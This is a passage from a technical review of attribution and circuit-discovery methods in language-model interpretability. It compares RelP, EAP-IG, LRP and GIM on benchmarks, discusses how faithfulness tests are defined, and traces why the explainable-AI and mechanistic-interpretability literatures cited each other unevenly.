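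Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best attribution method on the *MIB* benchmark, but their own figures show a tie. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, scoring connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers instead of neurons. The table gives the circuit-model distance, for which lower is better:

| Method | John and Mary | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
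|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP beats every other method only on the hard science questions. Plain EAP, the oldest method in the table, has the same average score and does better than RelP on two of the five tasks. The comparison also slightly favours RelP, because its scores come from its best-performing variant, while the other scores were copied from the original benchmark paper. RelP's large gains for neurons therefore do not extend to coarse components in this test.

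*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) provides a less favourable comparison. It used RelP and EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The circuit for each task consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples.

They then measured each circuit's necessity and specificity gap. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from removing the circuit than from removing a random set of similar units, as a share of normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

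| | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For neurons, RelP and EAP-IG did about equally well. For heads and MLP layers, removing the circuits RelP found did only slightly more damage than removing random components, while removing the circuits EAP-IG found did much more.

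Part of that difference may come from the kinds of components each method selected. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for a typical example contained 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers. Removing nearly all the MLP layers will ruin performance on most tasks, and too few remain outside the circuit to form a similar random set. EAP-IG's 0.56 may therefore overstate how well it found the components that matter for a particular task, and its specificity gap of almost zero also suggests this. Even if so, RelP's 0.11 is still low.

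The version of RelP that the researchers used may also have contributed. They followed the rules of Arora and colleagues, with frozen attention, and took the coefficients from the contrasting prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took the coefficients from the prompt of interest and did not freeze attention.

The two methods also selected largely different units. The overlap between two circuits is the number of units they share divided by the number in either. For the same task, RelP and EAP-IG circuits had an overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLP layers and 0.16 for neurons. By comparison, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 for heads and MLP layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* concludes that a circuit's structure depends on the attribution method, so a researcher who uses only one method should be cautious about calling its output the model's circuit for a task.

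### Other routes from propagation to circuits

Circuit discovery had used local propagation rules before RelP. In 2024, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues, in Bin Yu's group at Berkeley, adapted contextual decomposition, which W. James Murdoch and colleagues had introduced in 2018 to explain recurrent language models. The method splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a remainder, then carries both parts forward. If an activation of 3 consists of 1 from the source and 2 from elsewhere, multiplying by a weight of 2 gives 2 and 4. Like LRP, the method needs special rules for nonlinear functions, but it works forward from a component instead of backward from the output. Hsu and colleagues reported that it was better than ACDC and EAP at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

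LRP's developers used a third approach, pruning. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) extended their institute's earlier pruning work on image classifiers. They scored individual weights by relevance and removed the lowest-scoring ones until the model's accuracy on a task began to fall. The remaining weights formed the circuit, which is therefore the same for every prompt.

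On the John and Mary task with OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced much smaller circuits than gradients or activations did. The experiment also compared LRP with Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight from its size and its input activations and needs no backward pass. Wanda was competitive, but LRP found smaller circuits when each method was at its best setting.

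Wanda, the simpler method, was slightly better than LRP for general compression. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues removed half the weights from three Llama-type models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Llama 2 7B's perplexity rose from 5.48 to 6.94 with Wanda and to 7.14 with LRP. Wanda did better in five of their six comparisons of perplexity and accuracy. Their explanation is that LRP traces what produced a particular output, which matters more for isolating one task than for finding weights that are useless in general.

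They also tried to remove unwanted behaviour. They scored neurons on 93 prompts that had led OPT to write highly toxic text, subtracted each neuron's relevance on ordinary prompts, and deleted the 100 neurons most specific to toxicity. Average toxicity fell, and perplexity on Wikipedia text did not get worse. However, their prompt-by-prompt results are for the same 93 prompts used to choose the neurons, so they show that the deletion worked on those prompts but not that it would prevent toxic answers to new ones.

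### When patching itself is misleading

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues judged their scores on the John and Mary task only by agreement with activation patching. This is a reasonable standard for a method meant to approximate patching, but it can't reveal effects that patching itself misses. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) studied one such effect, which they call self-repair, inside attention.

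Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher removes the first token's attention score, the softmax gives all the weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output unchanged. Removing both scores reduces it to 0. Patching one score at a time therefore makes each look irrelevant, although the head depends on the pair.

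The gradient has the same blind spot. With attention weights w and values v, the gradient of the output with respect to the attention score of token j is

wⱼ · (vⱼ − output)

For the first token, this is 0.5 · (1 − 1) = 0. So a gradient method can match patching exactly here and still miss both tokens.

Gradient interaction modification (GIM) changes the backward pass so that such scores receive more credit. It keeps the model's normal forward pass but recomputes the softmax for the gradient at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more even. If the three attention scores are 4, 4 and 0, for example, a temperature of 2 makes the gradient for the first score more than three times as large. GIM also freezes normalization and, following a rule from AttnLRP, halves gradients wherever the model multiplies two activations together. It is designed to give credit to parts that patching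 would rate near zero, whereas the softmax repair in AtP\* is meant to predict the result of patching more accurately.

Edin and colleagues removed components cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones, to expose redundancy that can't be seen by patching one component at a time. They compared GIM with attribution patching, the softmax repair from AtP\* and integrated gradients for finding circuits, and report that GIM was more faithful across models from three families. They chose GIM's temperature of 2 using one of their seven models and two of their six datasets, so a small part of the evaluation was not independent of that choice. They did not compare GIM with RelP.

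Redundancy also occurs among MLP neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that work together on many prompts. They built on the finding by Arora and colleagues that neuron circuits can be small, but did not use RelP. For each of 10 million prompts, they selected neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient, then looked for neurons that they had often selected together. They also compared eight scoring formulas on a smaller set of prompts, but RelP was not among them. Groups found using the absolute value of activation times gradient explained part of the model's computation on 9.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 6.3 per cent for gradients alone, no more than 2.7 per cent for activations alone, and 2.9 per cent for randomly shuffled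 groups.

One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues removed almost all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and measured the KL divergence between the model's resulting and normal predictions. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, 0.06 to 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. Patching these neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Patching is therefore a less reliable standard for judging RelP when a behaviour involves redundant neurons.

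## What in circuit discovery has no earlier equivalent?

Even if the formulas are old, defenders of circuit research can argue that it does something new with them. A heatmap over pixels has no obvious standard of correctness, so people tend to judge it by whether it looks sensible, whereas an attribution patching score predicts the result of a particular experiment that anyone can run. That experiment compares two prompts that differ in one detail, so it isolates one step of the computation. Defenders can add that researchers can score learned features with recognizable meanings instead of pixels, and use the scores to find a circuit they can test as a whole by keeping, removing or steering it.

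This argument is only partly right. Explainable AI researchers had already checked scores against experiments and used reference inputs. But they had nothing quite like a transcoder, and their tests mostly measured a model's output rather than its intermediate steps.

### A score that an experiment can check

Occlusion, a standard method for images, covers one patch of a picture and measures how far the classifier's score falls. That is as well defined an intervention as activation patching, except that it changes the input. Other heatmaps did not aim to predict the result of covering a patch, so they needed a separate test. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed one that extended an experiment from the original LRP paper. It became known as pixel-flipping:

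1. Divide the image into small squares, and rank them by their heatmap scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked square with random pixel values, and record the classifier's score.
3. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones altered, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the drops in the classifier's score, counting the original image as a drop of zero.

If f(xₖ) is the score after k replacements and L is the number of squares replaced, the result for one image is

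(1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), with k running from 0 to L

Suppose the score starts at 10 and falls to 4, 3 and 3 as we replace three squares one at a time. The average drop, counting the start as 0, is (0 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 4 = 5. If replacing the same squares in the opposite order gives 10, 9 and 3, the average drop is only 2, so the first ranking was better. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares in each of 5,040 images from three collections. LRP did best on all three, and on one of them plain gradients did worse than a random order.

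Pixel-flipping tests only the order of the scores, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 get the same result as 300, 2 and 1. An attribution patching score estimates how much a patch would change the output metric, so it can be wrong even when the ranking is right. However, circuit discovery also uses its scores mostly for ranking.

A method can also do well on pixel-flipping for the wrong reason. In a 2020 review, Samek and colleagues found that integrated gradients made the classifier's score fall fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. They linked the early drop to adversarial examples, in which changing a few sensitive pixels makes a network misclassify an object that is still visible.

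Other researchers had compared predicted effects with measured ones, including Ancona's group, which did so for inputs in 2017. Molchanov and colleagues had already compared activation times gradient with the exact effect of removing each channel. The average rank correlation within a layer was 0.81 for an image network adapted to recognize birds, but 0.58 for the same type of network trained on ImageNet, a large, general photo collection. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) repeated the comparison on a newer network and found very high correlations, slightly higher for a second-order Taylor estimate than for a first-order one.

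Circuit researchers have studied the errors in gradient-based estimates more closely than earlier work did. Kramár and colleagues proposed a way to put a statistical bound on the size of the effects that attribution patching misses. They set aside the components it ranks highest, then patch random groups of the rest. If those groups have little effect, a large missed effect is unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues found that attribution patching tends to make similar errors for the same components across prompts. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. They measured exact effects on a few calibration prompts, averaged each component's error, and added that average to later estimates. For factual statements, this correction reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent in two Qwen models. On the John and Mary task, it raised the error by 52 per cent in one of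 these models, probably because the researchers were more likely to measure components with high estimates during calibration.

Molchanov and colleagues had found that even exact measurements of single components may not show which ones are best to remove together. They got a better network when they first removed the channels whose individual removal changed the loss least, rather than those whose individual removal lowered it most. The idea of a score that can be checked against a target is therefore old, and the work on the score's errors extends it.

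### Prompts matched in all but one detail

A matched prompt acts as a control. Suppose a component has an activation of 5 on both the original and matched prompts, and a gradient of 2. With a reference of zero, its attribution patching score is (0 − 5) · 2 = −10. With the matched prompt as the source run, the score is (5 − 5) · 2 = 0. The component may be essential, perhaps because it detects that the text is in English, but its activation doesn't depend on the detail that changed.

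DeepLIFT uses the same subtraction to remove whatever the input and its reference have in common. A photograph and a black image have very little in common, so almost everything the network does with the photograph remains in the attribution. Circuit discovery improves on this by using a closely matched reference, which DeepLIFT's mathematics already allowed.

Contrastive explanation, another part of explainable AI, aims to explain why a model gave one answer instead of another. Leino's group did this in 2018 using the difference between two class scores. In 2022, Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig applied gradient × input to the difference between the scores of two possible next words in language models. Like the logit difference in circuit research, such a metric cancels anything that supports both answers equally. But it contrasts only the outputs, whereas activation patching usually contrasts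 two prompts as well, which excludes more of the irrelevant computation.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) shows how much care it can take to match two runs well. It examines what makes a model start a citation when it answers from retrieved documents. It compares a run that has a relevant document with one that has a distractor, and measures the logit of an opening bracket minus the logit of a full stop. The analysis keeps only examples that share one template and for which the model clearly favors opposite tokens in the two runs. It patches single token positions only where the prompts diverge. These restrictions make the comparison clean, but the results may not hold for the excluded examples.

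Circuit tracing can build a graph from a single prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues still needed pairs of prompts for some questions. Their graphs show only active features, while a behaviour can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. To find them, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They expect such pairs to be important in many future analyses.

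Causal mediation analysis already used matched inputs, and Eckstein's group had combined them with gradients for images. Circuit discovery extends this work by using matched inputs to score every component of a language model.

### Learned units

Concept-based explanation had also moved beyond pixels and single neurons. In 2017, Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced TCAV. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates them from other pictures. It then uses the gradient to measure whether moving in that direction raises the score for "zebra". This is already a gradient score for a learned unit, but the user has to choose the concept in advance.

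Sparse autoencoders learn their features without such labels, so they can turn up concepts that nobody thought to test. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already used matrix factorization in 2018 to combine neurons into groups, and scored the groups. Ameisen and colleagues trace sparse dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to neuroscientists who used it on brain recordings. Scoring autoencoder features therefore extends earlier work to far more units that researchers can reuse from prompt to prompt.

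Transcoders have a better claim to be new, because they replace a step of the computation instead of describing the activations at one point. Ameisen and colleagues compare their replacement model to earlier proxy models, which are simpler to understand than the opaque models they imitate. Proxy models usually needed a specified task or some other supervision. Concept-based explanation has no close equivalent to replacing all of a language model's MLPs with units learned without labels.

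These units are new, but they may not be the right ones. Ameisen and colleagues used language models to rate how interpretable the units were, and transcoder features did better than neurons. But a cross-layer transcoder can simplify too much. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version moved them all into the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but it is wrong if the original model does work through those steps.

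Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features can also be mislabeled. They took one feature to represent any sum ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but few concepts in ordinary language can be checked so completely.

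### Testing a whole circuit

Circuit researchers measure completeness as well as faithfulness. Completeness is how much of a behaviour survives when the circuit is removed. Both tests have precedents. ERASER, a 2019 benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues, applied them to text classifiers by keeping only the words that an explanation highlighted, then removing only those words. Inside networks, Leino's group kept a few units in a layer, and Lu's group kept only the positions on a path.

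The newer tests extend the older ones by letting researchers replace single connections instead of the outputs of whole components. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), this difference determines what researchers can conclude from a test. If they replace every connection outside the circuit with its value from a contrasting prompt, information specific to the original prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. If they instead copy the circuit's components into a run on the contrasting prompt, the copied information can also travel along connections outside the circuit.

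Steering has precedents too. Dai's group, for example, silenced and amplified neurons that store facts. Circuit tracing adds predictions about how steering will affect the features between the altered ones and the output. When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their normal values. The features on the last-digit path became weaker, those for size were mostly unaffected, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95.

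The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but when the researchers did the same to the features for a number ending in 9, the answer was 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph had correctly separated the two kinds of path, but it did not fully explain the arithmetic. Testing a predicted chain of intermediate steps in this way is the part of circuit evaluation with the best claim to be new.

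### How circuit tracing did on its own tests

Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement for the 18-layer research model agreed with the original on the top token 50 per cent of the time. They tested only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

The corrected replacement for a single prompt matches the original's output by construction, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by removing features from the original, one at a time, on 20 prompts. They compared the effects on later features with the influence predicted by the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.72.

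The 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the important influences. It does not show whether the signs of those influences are correct, because the comparison used absolute values. The experiments also kept attention patterns fixed, so they could not reveal effects that come from changing where a head attends.

With attention fixed, a direct connection between two features is a fixed weight, so weakening the first feature almost has to change the second as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The informative tests are of indirect effects, where feature A should affect feature C through feature B.

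Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The replacement's predictions became less accurate with each further layer. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran fairly lenient steering experiments in their case studies. They usually changed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed much. These results support the main paths in a graph much better than its individual edge weights.

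### Faithfulness depends on how the rest is removed

Wang and colleagues reported that their hand-made circuit for the John and Mary task recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways, some scores were above 100 per cent or below zero.

The original test replaced components outside the circuit with their average values on similar sentences containing three different names. It also treated each component as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time. Replacing connections instead of components raised the score substantially. Using values from a single other prompt instead of averages lowered it, and so did ignoring token positions. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median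 score well above 100 per cent.

The faithfulness score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a faithfulness of 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first. On single prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model gave the two names nearly equal logits and the formula divides by the difference. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

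Some of this variation comes from asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries information about token positions. Replacing its value with one from another prompt preserves that information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so by this test the connection is not part of the circuit. It is part of the circuit if the test replaces the value with zero, which destroys the information. Conmy and colleagues had searched using values from other prompts but compared the results with the circuit defined by zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three search methods they tested, including a gradient-based one, recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

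Miller and colleagues infer that the replacement value helps define the task. A value of zero suits researchers who want the John and Mary circuit to include the decision to produce a name at all. With averages over similar sentences, the circuit leaves that decision out. Different tests can therefore require different circuits, and a faithfulness score means little unless researchers say exactly how they calculated it. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared all used different procedures.

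Explainable AI has the same problem with images. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) covered segments of photographs with various colours. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than using one colour throughout, particularly when the segments were small. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticizes pixel-flipping because altered images no longer resemble the training data, so a classifier's score may fall because of that mismatch rather than because the image has lost information. Circuit research has a practical advantage here, since taking replacement values from a matched prompt reduces the mismatch, but replacing thousands of connections at once can still put a model in an unusual state.

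### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits in the same network can pass the same strict test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own.

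Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logical operations. XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which give the same answers by different steps. On average, each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 readings consistent with its activations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not produce a unique explanation either. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different places altogether.

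Many of the 85 circuits may be near-duplicates, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. A completeness test would reject some of them. If two separate circuits can each compute XOR, removing one leaves the behaviour intact, which shows that neither is the whole explanation. But the test can't show which of hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit is right. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

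How far these findings apply to language models is uncertain, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size, but it fell when they trained one network on several logical operations at once, at least up to four. Language models are much larger and have far more to do, so the first trend would give them more explanations and the second fewer. RelP and EAP-IG find circuits with low overlap for the same task, which suggests that the problem persists in real models.

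## How far did the two traditions cite each other, and what did the gap cost?

Circuit researchers adopted integrated gradients early and credited its inventors, but few of them used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) before 2025. Citations are enough to establish this difference, but they are much weaker evidence of its causes, and any estimate of what the field lost because of it is an inference from dates and later experiments.

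### What Nanda knew

Nanda closed the post that introduced attribution patching with an overview of earlier research, which he called brief and incomplete. He wrote that plenty of people had attributed a metric to a model's internals, some of them with gradients, and that integrated gradients was his favourite such method. He said people usually apply it to a model's inputs, but that it transfers easily to internal activations. He had not found anything that used it to approximate "the small, counterfactual changes of patching".

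He also singled out *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah co-wrote in 2018. Earlier researchers had examined hidden activations to draw saliency maps over the input. This paper treated the activations as interesting in themselves, an approach Nanda considered similar in spirit to activation patching.

So Nanda knew that gradient attribution existed and worked on internal units, and he told his readers so. He didn't mention LRP, DeepLIFT, or the 2018 paper in which Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje multiplied the change in each hidden neuron by its gradient and compared the result with patching. He probably didn't know the 2018 paper, since it is so close to what he said he hadn't found. It is harder to tell why he left out LRP. His overview was short, and he may not have considered a method famous for pixel heatmaps relevant.

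Such lists also depend on how the author first came across an idea. Nanda first encountered activation patching in a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau and others on how GPT models store facts. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he credited the technique to that paper in his 2022 guide to the field, although Vig and colleagues had used it two years earlier. In his later post on attribution patching, he named Vig's study as the earliest he had seen. A missing citation may therefore mean just that the writer has not yet come across the older work.

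### Who cites whom

Citations between the two fields are difficult to count because academic databases miss much of the research on mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science for publications from 2024 and found 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence" and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability". They warn that the second search misses a lot, because many relevant papers never use the term and much of the research is on blogs and forums that the databases don't list. A broader search returns irrelevant papers on mechanisms in biology and physics. A citation count from the same databases would have the same gaps.

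Individual papers are a better guide. The table shows which of five papers and one blog post cite four of the main methods.

| Method | Works that cite it |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 2017 | Nanda, 2023; Zhang and colleagues, 2025; Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2025; Arora and colleagues, 2026; Barez and colleagues, 2026 |
| LRP, 2015 | Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024; Zhang and colleagues, 2025; Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2025; Barez and colleagues, 2026 |
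| LRP for transformers, 2022 and 2024 | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2025; Arora and colleagues, 2026 |
| Attribution patching, 2023 | Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024; Zhang and colleagues, 2025; Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2025 |

Some papers cite LRP without using it. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the 2015 paper in a list of saliency methods for images, and Barez and colleagues cite it when they remark that debates about attention echo older debates about feature attribution. Neither connects it to attribution patching. The two groups that cite LRP's transformer rules do so because they built relevance patching (RelP) from them.

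Arora and colleagues also cite the two traditions together. RelP replaces every nonlinearity with a linear approximation that holds for one input, and they cite both Ali and colleagues' LRP rules and two papers on transcoder graphs for this idea. In *Circuit Tracing*, by contrast, Ameisen and colleagues call frozen attention "a standard approach" and trace it to Anthropic's own 2021 paper, so by 2025 the same technique had two established lines of citation.

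Citation was also uneven within circuit research. The two papers that introduced integrated-gradients steps in March 2024 both credited the original method. The AtP\* paper, from the same month, corrected for saturated attention much as DeepLIFT would have, but cited no saliency research.

### What the complaints of reinvention are about

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected public complaints from natural language processing researchers, mostly on social media, that mechanistic interpretability reinvents older work. Jacob Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a small classifier on a layer's activations to test whether they encode some property, such as a word's part of speech. Yoav Artzi was reminded of a 2014 paper on word meanings. Yonatan Belinkov objected that a 2023 paper on reading and controlling a model's representations had ignored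 about five years of research on the same topics, including direct precedents and better baselines.

None of these complaints concerns gradients or LRP. Saphra and Wiegreffe separately point out that Olah coined the field's name to distance it from saliency methods, but gradient-based attribution then "re-emerged" as one of the field's own tools. Their examples are attribution patching and AtP\*. They are criticizing how the field defines itself, which is not evidence that anyone copied or overlooked LRP.

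A few months after complaining about the gap, Belinkov helped close it by co-writing both of the papers that brought integrated gradients into circuit discovery.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history suggests that the founders of circuit research and its later recruits had different reasons for not citing LRP. The founders came from computer vision, where gradient-based saliency was the dominant way to explain a model and where Saphra and Wiegreffe place LRP, so they had every opportunity to know about it. They had less reason to know the literature on language. When Saphra examined the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many cited the main vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference.

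Many later recruits came from outside machine learning, often because they worried about the risks of advanced AI. In popular tutorials, the earliest readings on language models dated from 2021 or 2022. Formal reviews can start almost as late. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones in mechanistic interpretability, the earliest from 2020. Their list includes no gradient-based attribution method, not even attribution patching. Someone who learned the field from such lists may never have heard of LRP, whereas a founder may have passed over it on purpose.

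LRP's developers have so far described the relationship as a natural progression. In the RelP paper, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write that explainable AI began with heatmaps and moved towards the internal structure of networks as models became more complex. They list circuit discovery as part of that shift, alongside their own group's work on relevant walks. They conclude that feature attribution methods can be integrated into mechanistic interpretability, and they do not claim that anyone reinvented LRP. Nanda is a co-author, so they were unlikely to make that claim, and its absence is weak evidence about what others in Berlin think.

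### The case that the literatures developed separately

Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution research split into three separate literatures that developed similar methods under different names. One attributes a model's behaviour to its inputs, another to its internal components and the third to its training data.

Research on training data also moved from a slow experiment to a faster estimate. The direct way to measure the influence of one training example is to remove it and train the model again. This is too slow for a large dataset, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the result with a Taylor expansion, without retraining. R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed influence functions for linear regression in 1980, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern AI models in 2017. Attribution patching likewise uses gradients to estimate the result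 of activation patching. This similarity supports the deflationary view that people with a slow experiment and a differentiable function will arrive at a gradient estimate whether or not they have read about one elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues arrange the methods in a table and treat most of the empty cells as untried ideas. The table shows how hard it is to know three literatures at once. They list no method that scores components with second-order gradients and suggest exploring the idea, but people who prune networks had been using second-order scores since 1990.

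The table's row for path methods pairs integrated gradients with Nanda's attribution version of path patching. These share little except the word "path", which refers to a path between two values in the first method and between two components in the second. Conductance would have been a closer match. Zhang and colleagues do acknowledge that definitions of a path can differ.

LRP appears in an appendix but not in the main table. The appendix mentions that LRP is equivalent to gradient × input but says this requires a network without biases, a condition Ancona and colleagues needed only for DeepLIFT. The reference list includes the 2015 LRP paper but not the work on deep Taylor decomposition or the LRP rules for transformers.

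Zhang and colleagues did not come to the subject as circuit researchers. Two of them, Tessa Han and Himabindu Lakkaraju, had co-written a 2022 paper that unified eight methods for explaining inputs but did not include LRP. LRP seems to have been marginal in part of explainable AI too, so the habits of circuit researchers can't fully explain why it arrived late.

Zhang and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the three areas have benefited from developing separately and will continue to do so. Each has its own goals and natural comparisons. For example, methods for scoring inputs compete with models that are interpretable by design, while methods for scoring components can be compared with pruning. Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are easier within a field. But some of the closest precedents for attribution patching had appeared in work on pruning, so even on this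 view, circuit researchers had a reason to read beyond their own literature.

### Why integrated gradients crossed over first

One explanation for the gap is where people published. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, circuit researchers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI alignment community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many academic researchers who studied language models did not know this community was growing, and circuit researchers may have mistaken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

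Blog posts are also awkward to cite. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who include Nanda, list Nanda's post under 2022, while Zhang and colleagues list it under 2023. Publication on blogs may well explain why a researcher in Berlin could miss attribution patching, but not why circuit researchers missed LRP, which had appeared in a journal in 2015 and, with rules for transformers, at ICML in 2022. Blogging may have contributed indirectly to that omission, since blog posts have no referees to ask about missing references.

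The difference in what the two traditions studied is a better explanation for that direction. Nanda was looking for a fast approximation to a particular experiment, while LRP was described as a way to divide a prediction among pixels or words so that the shares add up to the prediction. Someone searching for approximations to patching had no obvious reason to open a paper on pixel-wise explanation, even though the backward pass it described would have been useful. But mechanistic interpretability researchers did adopt integrated gradients, which its inventors had also presented as a way to attribute predictions to inputs.

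Distrust of methods that modify the backward pass might explain that exception. In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, this should change it. Plain gradients passed the test, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same heatmap. Two years later, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf reported a similar insensitivity for LRP's z⁺-rule. Methods that modify the backward pass therefore had a bad reputation by the time circuit researchers moved to language models. Integrated gradients uses ordinary gradients, so it wasn't one of these methods.

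Alexander Binder, who had helped to invent LRP, replied with several colleagues in 2023 that the randomization test was unreliable. Units with large activations tend to remain influential even after the layers above them are randomized, so a correct heatmap may change only a little, while a map of pure noise can do very well on the test. The reply makes the test weaker evidence against LRP, but it came too late to influence Nanda's project. By then the suspicion had spread well beyond methods that alter the backward pass. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite the 2018 paper for the general claim that gradient-based methods sometimes do no better than random baselines.

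The evidence that distrust kept LRP out of circuit research is circumstantial. Saphra and Wiegreffe document why Olah wanted a new term, which is different from a reason to reject LRP in particular. Olah was also willing to alter a backward pass, as he and his colleagues did for max pooling in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

Convenience explains the pattern at least as well. Integrated gradients works on any differentiable model without changes to the code that computes gradients. LRP requires someone to choose a rule for every kind of layer, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge as a disadvantage even for RelP. Before Ali and colleagues published rules for attention and normalization in 2022, a circuit researcher applying LRP to GPT-2 would have had to devise their own.

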